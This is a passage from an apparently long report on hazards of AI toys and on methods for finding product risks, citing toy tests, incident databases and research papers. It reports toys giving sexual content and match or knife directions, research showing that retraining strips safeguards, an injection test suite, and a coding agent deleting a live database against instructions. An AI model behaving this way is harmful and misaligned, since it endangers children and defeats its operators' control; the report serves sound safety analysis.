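One of Kumma's long conversations began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and things to do on a date. The researcher introduced a single word for unusual sexual tastes. The bear explained it, listed varieties and asked which the user would like to explore. In other conversations it brought up sexual scenarios that nobody had mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a young child is unlikely to use the researcher's words, but they were surprised by how far the bear went once somebody did.

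They present the answers as a sample because a toy often answers the same question differently the next time. The tests therefore don't show how often a child would run into these faults. In its own tests of AI toys, however, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27 per cent of the answers unsuitable for children. That share depends heavily on what the testers asked, and a child who mostly wants stories about dinosaurs would probably hear far fewer unsuitable answers.

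### Faults that come with the model

Kumma's faulty behaviour in long conversations seems to come from the model it ran on, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In August 2025, three months before the toy tests came out, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In December, PIRG published tests of a plastic bunny from Alilo, which claims the toy uses GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The bunny failed in much the same way. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that it took twenty minutes to get on to sexual topics, while Kumma took ten.

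Length alone may not have caused the failures, because in the longer conversations the researchers also approached the subject gradually, and in at least one they asked more persistently. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could ask the same question in the same words at minute one and minute thirty, with only harmless chat in between.

Miko 3 offers some indirect evidence that the build-up of a conversation matters. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, it had no record of the answer. Each question reached the model almost as if it were the first, so a user could not lead it anywhere gradually. This makes Miko 3 a duller companion, but it also prevents it from going wrong in the way Kumma did.

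A product doesn't have to pass on every fault of its model. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may well have used an OpenAI model too, although Murray and colleagues couldn't establish which one. The rocket still refused to discuss weapons during a game about Norse warriors. If the model was similar, Curio's own safeguards stopped a fault that FoloToy's didn't.

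Other odd answers are harder to trace. In December 2025, NBC News tested Miiloo, a toy from the Chinese company Miriat. Its answers included the statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China", according to Tangermann's *An AI-Powered Toy Is Regaling Children With Chinese Communist Party Talking Points*. That answer might come from the training data, the model developer's post-training or Miriat's instructions. A tester who has only the toy can't tell which, and each would need a different remedy.

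### Correct answers for the wrong listener

A model can also cause trouble without a fault that its developer would recognise. In November 2026 NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat whose maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that the cat graphically described the mass killings and rapes of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online shops after NBC contacted them.

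The history was real, and a student who put the same questions to an ordinary chatbot would want those answers. A developer that measures needless refusals would count withholding them as a mistake. The same goes for Miiloo's advice to hold a knife at 20 degrees to the sharpening stone, which is good advice for a cook. No test of the model on its own would flag either answer unless the testers had told the model, or pretended, that the user was three.

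Safeguards designed for adults can go wrong in the same way. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the BBC tested a teddy for three-year-olds, it answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. Such a reply may help an adult in danger, but it introduces a small child to a frightening subject that the child hadn't raised.

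A product can also reach someone it doesn't suit when no toy company is involved. Murray and colleagues cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, and whose family sued OpenAI for wrongful death. ChatGPT's age limit allowed him to use it with a parent's consent. His situation differed from an ordinary user's in more than age, and an age limit can't exclude people in crisis.

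### Minimum ages that the product contradicts

OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Meta and xAI set the same minimum for their chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18. Yet some toys for three-year-olds run on such models, or their makers say they do.

OpenAI has separate terms for consumers and developers. A person who opens ChatGPT accepts the consumer terms, which contain the age limit. A toy company that pays to use the model accepts the developer terms, which require it to "keep minors safe" and to keep unsuitable content away from them. The child who uses the toy accepts neither set. A toy for a three-year-old can therefore comply with the developer terms while doing something that the consumer terms rule out. Yet OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with putting one inside a teddy bear.

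US Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand pointed to the same conflict in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked why a company that warns parents about its chatbot would agree to work with Mattel, the maker of Barbie.

Google's written rule is stricter, since it forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. Yet Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as using Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, because naming a well-known model helps sell a toy.

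Sellers also give contradictory ages for the same toy. A coalition of child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave 16 to 18 in the age settings. Common Sense Media describes cuddly, colourful toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements are full of children aged three to eight. Such a label may protect the seller in a dispute, but it doesn't change who plays with the toy. ISO/IEC include the predictable behaviour of children in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and young children's use of a toy is predictable when its advertisements feature children of that age.

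A minimum age of 13 also gives a product maker less information than it might seem to. American law on children's online privacy applies below that age, so a company could choose the limit for that reason alone. The limit doesn't show whether the developer tested the model with young children and got bad results, or never tested it with them. Either way, the toy maker should assume it will have to do that testing itself.

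AI companies could at least find out which of their customers are building toys. In 2026, PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each.

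### What the product maker changes

Product makers usually start by writing standing instructions that give the model a name, a character and a way of speaking. The robot Miko 3 presents itself as a "best buddy" from the moment a child opens the box. When Murray and colleagues told the robot they were leaving, it sometimes gave a neutral goodbye, but once it replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". Another time it put on a scared expression, covered its face with its hands and rocked from side to side. The researchers hadn't seen Miko's instructions, so they couldn't tell how much of the wording came from the model, but the frightened face was created by the product maker.

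A persona can also make dangerous information more appealing. When Kumma's owner selects a Mistral model instead of GPT-4o, the bear explains how to light a match step by step, compares the strike to a tiny guitar strum and ends the list with "Puff, like a birthday candle". The bear also says that matches are for grown-ups, warns against playing with them alone and offers to talk about fireflies instead, but a four-year-old would probably remember the comparison to a candle.

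Some changes involve the software around the model. FoloToy told PIRG that it did not use OpenAI's tools for detecting harmful content and had developed its own. Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over, so the model received a request to dance as a question about the game and answered that question. Neither the speech recognition developer nor the model developer would find this fault by testing its own software separately.

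Retraining alters the model itself. Researchers first measured its effect on safeguards in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's retraining service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model. Retraining on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made the model comply with almost any harmful request. Common training sets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the safeguards, though by less, and this result is more worrying for an honest toy company.

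Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation a year later in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" tends to go on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" tends to fulfil the harmful request. Retraining on a few hundred obliging answers can unintentionally change those opening words. When the team limited how much retraining could change them, the safeguards held up better. A simpler defence is to mix examples of good refusals into the new training data, which reduced but did not eliminate the damage in the 2023 experiments.

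Those models are several generations old, so the figures don't apply to the ones that companies rent today, but the general problem remains. The insecure-code experiment showed that narrow retraining can also spoil answers on unrelated subjects, and Zhang and colleagues found no training schedule that clearly prevented this. Filtering dangerous knowledge out before training is harder to undo by retraining. It suits specialised knowledge about weapons, but not household dangers, because a bear has to warn children about them.

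A product maker that retrains a model should therefore assume that the developer's safety results no longer apply and run the tests again. This is hard when the developer has kept its test questions private, which it may have good reason to do.

### A different model in the same bear

FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma after the 2025 tests, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. FoloToy says it chose to pause sales so it could carry out an internal safety audit instead of fixing the bear bit by bit while still selling it. The bear was back on the market less than two weeks after OpenAI's suspension. Futurism found that the web page where owners choose a model now offered GPT-5.1.

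An outsider can learn little about what runs inside such a toy. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy went on advertising GPT-5.1. The advertisement may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a second account or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was less clear than before which model produced the bear's answers.

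Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, compares changing a toy's software to changing its material. If a manufacturer changed the material of a stuffed animal, few people would object to testing it again. A Kumma bear bought in the summer of 2025 may have run on several AI models without anyone being required to tell the family.

In this case the change seems to have been for the better. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, and Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Miko 3 protested less when the researchers left. Two others did badly. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and gave directions for lighting a match. Alilo's bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. It also suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags, and proposed that it and the child go and check. Daily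 Voice reports that the filters on both toys became less reliable as the conversations continued.

| | Kumma | Alilo's bunny |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in 2025 | Explicit after about ten minutes | Explicit after about twenty minutes |
| Maker's response | Stopped sales and audited its toys | Told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review" |
| Tests in 2026 | Ended inappropriate conversations | Explicit again as conversations continued |

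Two products are too few to show that taking a toy off the market works and that promising a review doesn't. FoloToy may have changed the model, the filter, the instructions or all of them, and if most of the improvement came from a newer model, the bear might have improved without any pause in sales. Both companies also knew roughly what PIRG would ask, because it had published its questions and the answers. FoloToy could have fixed those particular conversations and little else. Testers who had never published anything about Kumma, and who tried new subjects, would give better evidence.

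The comparison at least shows that a small company can make a talking bear much harder to steer into unsafe conversation. It also shows that a maker's announcement that it has reviewed a toy is not evidence that the toy is safe, so someone has to test it again.

A toy that improves in one respect may still have other hazards. PIRG found in 2026 that Curio's rocket, which did well on conversation in 2025, listened to everything said nearby whenever it was on. A robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo photographed a researcher while the setting meant to prevent this was on. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon has since removed toys from several of these makers and that California has passed a temporary ban on some AI toys.

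### What people who build on other companies' models do

Toy makers rarely describe how they work. The closest available account is a study of software developers more generally. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build products on models that somebody else trained. They interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They also sorted 874 reports by type of failure, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

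Of the 86 survey respondents, 97 per cent rated checking the data used for retraining as very or extremely important, and 96 per cent said the same of checking the model's original training data. But only 3 of the 18 people interviewed described examining what was in a dataset, and 5 described reading up on the model's ethical record or its reliability. Three mentioned working out who the users would be and what might be sensitive for them, which would be the first thing for a toy maker to do.

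Most of them did test, with fourteen describing some kind of safety evaluation. For one of the fourteen, this meant picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers looked safe. Eight relied on the model's supplier to have followed good practice. Asking users about safety problems was the least common practice in the survey, and about one respondent in eight never did it.

Developers also gave "irresponsible and unintended use", in which a decent model reaches the wrong person, the lowest importance score of any concern, 4.21 out of 5, yet 30.9 per cent of the incidents involved it. The gap is only suggestive. The highest score was just 4.56, so developers still considered the problem important, and the database includes cases such as self-driving cars running red lights, which have little to do with companies that rent a language model.

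The interviews may also give an inaccurate picture of ordinary practice. The team wrote to 667 people on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, plus five of its own contacts. People who agree to an hour's interview may be more conscientious than average, in which case ordinary practice is worse than what they described. On the other hand, some may have read about a model without mentioning it.

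### What gets lost between the two companies

Four interviewees complained that the models they used were poorly documented, and survey respondents ranked poor documentation among the most serious obstacles, equal to a shortage of staff. Model cards and similar documents, in which developers summarise a model's tests and limits, are supposed to fill this gap. A toy maker would want to know which ages and languages the developer tested, how long the test conversations were, and what instructions the model was given when it produced its good results. If the document omits those instructions, the toy maker could mistake a score that depended on them for a property of the model itself.

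Information also fails to get from the product maker to the model's developer. The developer receives text from the toy, and "Where are the plastic bags?" looks the same whether it comes from a parent packing lunch or a four-year-old. The product maker knows the toy's recommended age, the character it wrote for the toy and the complaints it has received. It has no obvious reason to share these, especially if a complaint might lead the developer to cut off its access to the model.

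Parents get the least information about which model a toy uses. Murray and colleagues found that neither Miko 3's packaging nor its product page mentioned the model, and Curio named its suppliers only in the fine print. A parent who reads that GPT-4o has a problem with long conversations can't easily find out whether the warning applies to their child's toy.

### Who should be looking?

OpenAI says that its rules bind every developer that uses its models and that those developers must keep minors safe. It also says it checks automatically for misuse and acts against companies that break the rules. There is a good argument for putting the main burden on the product maker. Only the maker has the whole toy, with its microphone, persona and filter, and only the maker knows that the user is four. A test of the model can't reveal a misheard name or a frightened face. At least one of Gao and colleagues'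 interviewees had used this kind of knowledge well. His product recognised rural children's speech, so his team worked with local organisations to record their accents.

R.J. Cross of PIRG, who co-wrote the toy reports, takes the opposite view. She says AI companies that have not released a version of their own chatbots for young children let anyone with a credit card build one, which leaves child safety to "unvetted third parties". The model's developer has more staff and data than the toymaker, and it sees the traffic from every toy that uses its model. If long conversations defeat the safeguards in one toy, they may do the same in others, and a correction to the model could reach all of them at once. FoloToy learned about its bear's problem from a consumer group, three months after OpenAI had publicly described the underlying weakness.

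Pendley proposes that the manufacturer arrange and pay for a new safety evaluation whenever it changes the model, the filter or what the toy can talk about. The model's supplier would have to cooperate, and an independent tester would evaluate significant changes. This seems about right for most of the hazards in these toys, because they depend on who is listening and how the parts fit together. The developer would still have to find faults that every product will inherit and ask at sign-up whether the product is for children, because nobody else can do either job well.

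The arrangement only works if there is a manufacturer to hold to it. Nobody could find out who made the teddy the BBC tested. For a toy like that, only the model's supplier and the toy's seller are left who could look for the hazard.

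## Which hazards do developers overlook, and what helps them see more?

Model developers and product makers tend to overlook certain kinds of hazard. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing the risks developers warn about with those researchers list and with the harms that have occurred.

### What developers warn about

Large companies and individual developers share models on Hugging Face, often with a model card. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects. Only 14 per cent had one, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of others. In most of them, the developer had never filled in the site's standard template, which asks for details of the risks. Only about 2 per cent of all the cards named an actual risk.

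GPT-4o then sorted the developers' warnings and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories. For the researchers' view, the team used the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The table shows four of the categories and their share of each source.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
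| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other warnings concerned biased or toxic output (44 per cent) and technical failings (37 per cent), such as trouble with long texts. These warnings are sensible, since the two categories make up about half of the recorded incidents. But developers seldom warned that people might misuse a model that works well, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of the incidents. One card for a video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces", but a reader would be unlikely to connect this with the fake videos that swindlers used to take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants.

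The percentages are less exact than they look. Rao and colleagues counted copied warnings every time they appeared, so the developers' column partly reflects which cards other people copy. A developer who adds ten warnings about bias also lowers the share for malicious use, even without having overlooked it. Still, the gap for malicious use is large, and it is consistent with a survey by Gao, Lin and colleagues in which developers rated unintended use the least important concern.

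The figures for overreliance are harder to interpret. Companion apps may make people dependent more often than the low share of incidents suggests, because newspapers seldom report on a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends. Researchers give the subject more than three times the weight it has among incidents, and these data can't show which weight is more accurate.

The cards are more than two years old, and leading developers now publish much longer documents about their main models. But on Hugging Face, the share of cards with a section on risks had fallen from 17 per cent in October 2022, and the sections had become shorter. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and their developers reuse the older models' risk sections. A toy company that adapts a downloaded model could therefore receive a warning written for a different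 model.

### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues studied 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. For each incident, they recorded the harm and the one failure mode closest to it in the chain of events.

| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% |
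| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

A case from each of the three largest groups shows how the coding works. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and the team classed this under deployment, as a design that encourages overreliance. Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, which counts as misuse. Near Baltimore, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil carrying it. This counts as a model failure. The harm would have been slight if somebody had looked at the picture before the police acted.

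A third of all the incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of minors. In cases like the one in Almendralejo, where the girls at risk had never used the app, a developer who tests only what the app does to its users would miss the hazard. A hazard analysis can catch it if the team lists everyone the product could affect before listing what could go wrong.

Assigning only one failure mode to each incident affects the totals. Jiao and colleagues note that the Character.AI chatbot also lacked a way to direct a suicidal user to help, but the counts don't include this failure. The model often comes early in the chain of events, before the product and its users, so choosing the cause closest to the harm probably raises the totals for deployment and misuse. If the team had counted every contributing cause, the model's share might have been well above 15 per cent.

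The boundaries between groups are also debatable. Snap added a chatbot to Snapchat, an app with many teenage users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a violation of what the setting required, not as a defect in the model. Others might call a model defective if it has a user's age and ignores it.

Two annotators independently coded the same 150 incidents to test how consistent the coding was. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Researchers conventionally want 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure modes provisional. The annotators had most trouble distinguishing breaches of social expectations from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious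 use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the four totals are probably more reliable than the finer counts beneath them.

The choice of incidents is a bigger problem, because they come from public databases that rely mainly on English-language news, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. These sources favour sudden and shocking events. The collection has 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but sexualisation may not be four times as common among children. Many entries can also involve the same product, and no entry includes a child's own account of what happened.

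### Were the products "safe by benchmark"?

The paper's title implies that these products had passed safety tests before they harmed children. The data can't establish this, because Jiao and colleagues didn't record whether any model had been benchmarked, what it scored or even which company supplied it. A set of questions for chatbots also doesn't apply to some of the incidents, which involve video recommendations, a robot in a shopping centre and a driverless taxi.

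For a proper test, researchers would compare the pre-release scores of the models in the products involved in the incidents with those of models in similar products that had about as many young users but no reported incidents. If the two groups had scored equally well, the benchmark would be a poor guide to children's safety.

The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that most of the reported failures depended on where someone had deployed the AI, which rules the company ignored, or what another person wanted to do with it. Typing questions into the model alone would probably not have revealed these failures. It also would not have revealed that the plush cat in the toy tests gave accurate accounts of massacres to three-year-olds.

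### Using past incidents

Developers can find hazards they wouldn't think of unaided by reading about other companies' failures. Public collections include the AI Incident Database, which groups press reports of the same event; AIAAIC, a repository curated by hand; and an OECD monitor that clusters news stories.

In 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny as a "challenge". The maker of the talking bear might read about this and notice that nobody has considered dares. It could then add to its list the hazard that the bear proposes a game that would injure a child, and write fifty test prompts that might lead the bear to do so, such as "I'm bored" and "What shall we do now?"

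A talking toy bear can also catch fire or lose an eye that a toddler swallows, and older records are more useful for identifying these hazards. In *RECALL-MM*, Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues organised 6,874 American product recalls from 2000 to 2024 so that designers can search for products like their own. Fire, falls and choking were the most common hazards, and 1,201 of the recalls involved toys and other children's products.

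Incident reports are less helpful about remedies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract what people did after each incident from 9,705 entries in the three AI collections. In more than three-quarters of the entries that could be classified, the responses included restrictions, legal action, payments or denials, which an existing MIT list of safety measures didn't cover. An article may report that a company promised a fix, but the classification doesn't show whether the company carried it out or whether it worked. The maker of Alilo's bunny promised a rigorous review, but its toy failed PIRG's tests again a year later.

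### Checking tests against incidents

Incident records can also show what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers AI agents that can send messages or change files. They collected 602 candidate reports and had 487 records after merging duplicates. In 92 records, nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of these 92 incidents caused real harm. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

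The team then examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The tests correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system, not including consumer chatbots. Because the tests only cover attacks, an agent could pass them all and still delete a family's photographs when its owner asks it to tidy up.

A toy company could make the same comparison on a sheet of paper. It would list past incidents with talking toys down the side and its own tests across the top, then mark each box where the test would have caught the incident. Any row without a mark shows a gap in the tests.

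The comparison works even though the registry can't show how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble, and the mix of records depends on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied the largest block of records. In the main group that Kumar and colleagues analyse, 24 per cent of records involve real harm, or 31 per cent if that website is excluded. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the system's safeguards performed. The team's employer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products for agents, but the records link to their sources, so anyone can check them.

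### Matching incidents to a planned product

A company with a dozen employees won't read thousands of incident reports. Several research tools try to pick out the relevant ones or to prompt ideas in other ways. AHA! (2023) uses language models and crowd workers to write short examples of how an AI system's failures could hurt different people. While a developer writes instructions for a model, Farsight (2024) retrieves news about incidents that resemble the text, then suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

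Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that makes the comparison more explicit. GPT-4o reads the description of a product and fills in eight fields, including the technology, the field of application, the users and whether people type or speak to it. It has already done the same for 2,034 incidents. RiskLens then gives each incident a score:

score = S(w₁m₁ + … + w₈m₈ + w₉t + b)

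Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that field and 0 if they don't. The *w*s are weights, *t* measures how similar the wording of the two descriptions is, *b* is a constant, and S converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar could happen with the new product, rates its likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests safeguards.

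For Fryda, a digital wallet, RiskLens selected an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that compares only the wording of descriptions selected a dispute over the images used to train an image generator. The Character.AI case is clearly more useful, although a wallet and a companion chatbot seem to have little in common.

The weights are a problem for a product like the bear. A match on technology counts for 1.18 and a match on users for 0.65, so an incident with a chatbot for accountants could rank above one with a different kind of AI for small children. Tang and colleagues later added thirteen fields suggested by study participants, including one for vulnerable groups, but that field ranked fifteenth of 21 by weight. The weights came from training on GPT-4o's relevance ratings of incidents, not on data about which past failures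 recurred in later products.

GPT-4o also judged the results. It picked RiskLens's choice over the simpler method's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86 per cent), and at a similar rate for products that appeared later. This partly measures how well RiskLens learned to imitate GPT-4o. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which is somewhat reassuring, though people outside the team would have been better judges.

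In the user study, 21 people who knew AI well, mainly graduate students and researchers, each diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after exploring RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling" and that the incident reports had made that judgment easier to defend.

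The study had no control group, so the improvement might have come from spending another hour on the problem. No independent rater assessed the plans either, and greater confidence is a drawback if the plan still omits the worst hazard. A more convincing study would give half the participants RiskLens and the rest an hour with a search engine. Safety engineers who didn't know which group wrote each plan would then count the serious hazards in each. Even a tool that passed this test could only remind people of failures that someone has already reported.

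### AI systems as hazard analysts

Developers can also ask an AI model to do the analysis. Hong and colleagues used one to help generate ideas for their hiking chatbot and ended up with far more hazards than they could follow up. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a more exact version of the task. They collected 3,000 cases from the car industry, with answers from certified safety engineers, and scored the models on 1,000 of them.

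Each case puts the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it shouldn't, in a different situation. The model first describes what could happen and who could be hurt. It then rates how often the situation arises (exposure), how bad the injuries would be (severity) and whether the driver or others could still prevent them (controllability). A fixed table converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the requirements get stricter from A to D.

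Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that assigns the three ratings using a few simple rules, such as "severity is highest if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved". All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the scores for ratings weight rare and common levels equally.

| Task | Best AI model | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people at risk | 1.00 | – |
| Describe the chain of events | 0.20 | – |
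| Rate exposure | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Rate severity | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Rate controllability | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reach the right safety level | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The models were excellent at naming who could be hurt but poor at most of the other tasks. The table shows only the best result for each task. Wu and colleagues tested each model with two styles of instruction, for 18 combinations in total. The simple rules did better than 13 of them on controllability and 12 on severity.

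The paper says that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.20 on the chain of events. The low scores may be partly due to the test. In one example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road and the model's answer mentions a straight one, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the model couldn't be expected to include it.

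The mistakes in the ratings are more serious. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a person was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid an accident, but the model gave controllability the worst rating, which raised the safety level from B to D. That error would waste money, but others rated hazards too low, which is dangerous. When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, they rated 41 per cent of the cases from levels A to C as QM, up from 15 per cent without the explanation. An engineer who trusted a rating more because it came with a careful explanation would often have been misled.

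SAFARI covers one malfunction in one industry, and models newer than GPT-5.5, the strongest one tested, may do better. Its results still suggest that the bear's maker could ask a model for two hundred things that a three-year-old might call medicine, since a bad suggestion takes only a moment to read. But the maker shouldn't let the model fill in the severity and occurrence columns of its FMEA.

### A tool that checks its own analysis

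Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to make AI-written analyses more systematic with a tool that follows the steps of STPA. A language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the diagram of who controls what. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for each of the four ways each command could go wrong, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any.

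Other software then checks the model's analysis for vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", cited safety standards that aren't on a list of real ones, and claims that the analysis is complete. The tool won't produce a PDF to send to others until an engineer fixes the errors or gives a written reason for ignoring them.

The team also ran STPA on the tool itself and found hazards that an engineer thinking only about brakes or pumps might overlook, such as an unnoticed change of model between two runs. A pair of strong models identified all eight of the team's rules for preventing such problems, while a weaker pair identified three.

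The tool also gives the model 21 written rules, such as never to invent a standard. To test them, the team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The team wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so the result mainly shows that the model followed their instructions.

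The number of dangerous commands that the tool listed depended heavily on which model it used. For the same three systems (an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's automatic landing), it listed an average of 45 per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineers analysed the systems for comparison, so the longer lists might include many real dangers that the shorter ones lacked, or they might be mostly rewordings and trivia. Either way, a company that used only GPT-4o would have received a document with every slot accounted for and no sign that another model would have listed about four times as many commands.

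### Lists that look complete

Filling every slot makes a list complete only for the commands in the diagram, which in this case the model drew. The tool also filled eight slots with "not applicable" when one model's answers broke off halfway, and recorded this in its log. A reader who saw only the finished table could easily think the model had assessed those eight commands as harmless.

Long lists can also score well in tests without being useful. Bolanos and colleagues had a language model predict hazards from descriptions of recalled products, and report a strong match with the real recalls in many categories. They counted a prediction as correct if the real hazard appeared anywhere in the model's list, with no penalty for extra entries. A model that named all ten types of hazard for every product would have scored 100 per cent, but its identical lists would not have helped designers identify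 the hazards of a particular product.

A team that reads a model's list of 183 fluent entries may feel that the job is done. It can guard against this by writing its own list first. The overlap between the two lists then gives a rough idea of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

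Suppose the bear's team finds 30 hazards, the model finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The model found half of the team's hazards. If it also found about half of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so about five are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, because the team and the model have probably read the same news stories, and both will find the well-known hazards first. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing hazards too low. Combining two AI models may be worse, since they learn from much of the same text. A nursery teacher who has never read an incident report would be a better second source, because she hears what three-year-olds say every day.

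## How is a known hazard removed or contained before release?

A maker has to address each known hazard, and product safety has a settled order of preference for doing so, set out in an ISO/IEC guide. The maker first changes the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then guards against what is left, then warns the user. Safety built into the design tends to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. A warning therefore must not replace a design change or a guard.

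| Preference | Kettle | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | A double wall that keeps the outside cool | Leave out a feature, or offer it only to some users |
| Add a guard | A switch that turns off an empty kettle | Train the model to respond safely, filter messages and replies, check ages, direct people in crisis to help, limit what an agent may do |
| Warn | "Caution: hot surface" | Labels, instructions, notices on the screen |

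Training a model to respond safely fits the ISO/IEC definition of safe design because it changes how the product behaves, but it is more prudent to count it as a guard. Trained behaviour is less durable than a physical feature such as a double wall, because persistent users get around it and a product maker can weaken it by retraining the model. Filtering the training data is closer to a true design change, though it can't remove hazards that depend on who is asking.

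Warnings work badly for products that talk. A three-year-old can't read the leaflet that comes with a talking bear. Anthropic tells users that Claude does not replace professional mental health care, but someone in distress may never see the notice. A warning may also fail to protect users who already know what it says. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations about AI chatbots from Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. Users who knew that their companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief. A label that reads "This is an AI" corrects the false belief that the companion is human, but the attachment doesn't seem to depend on that belief.

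### One row of a hazard log

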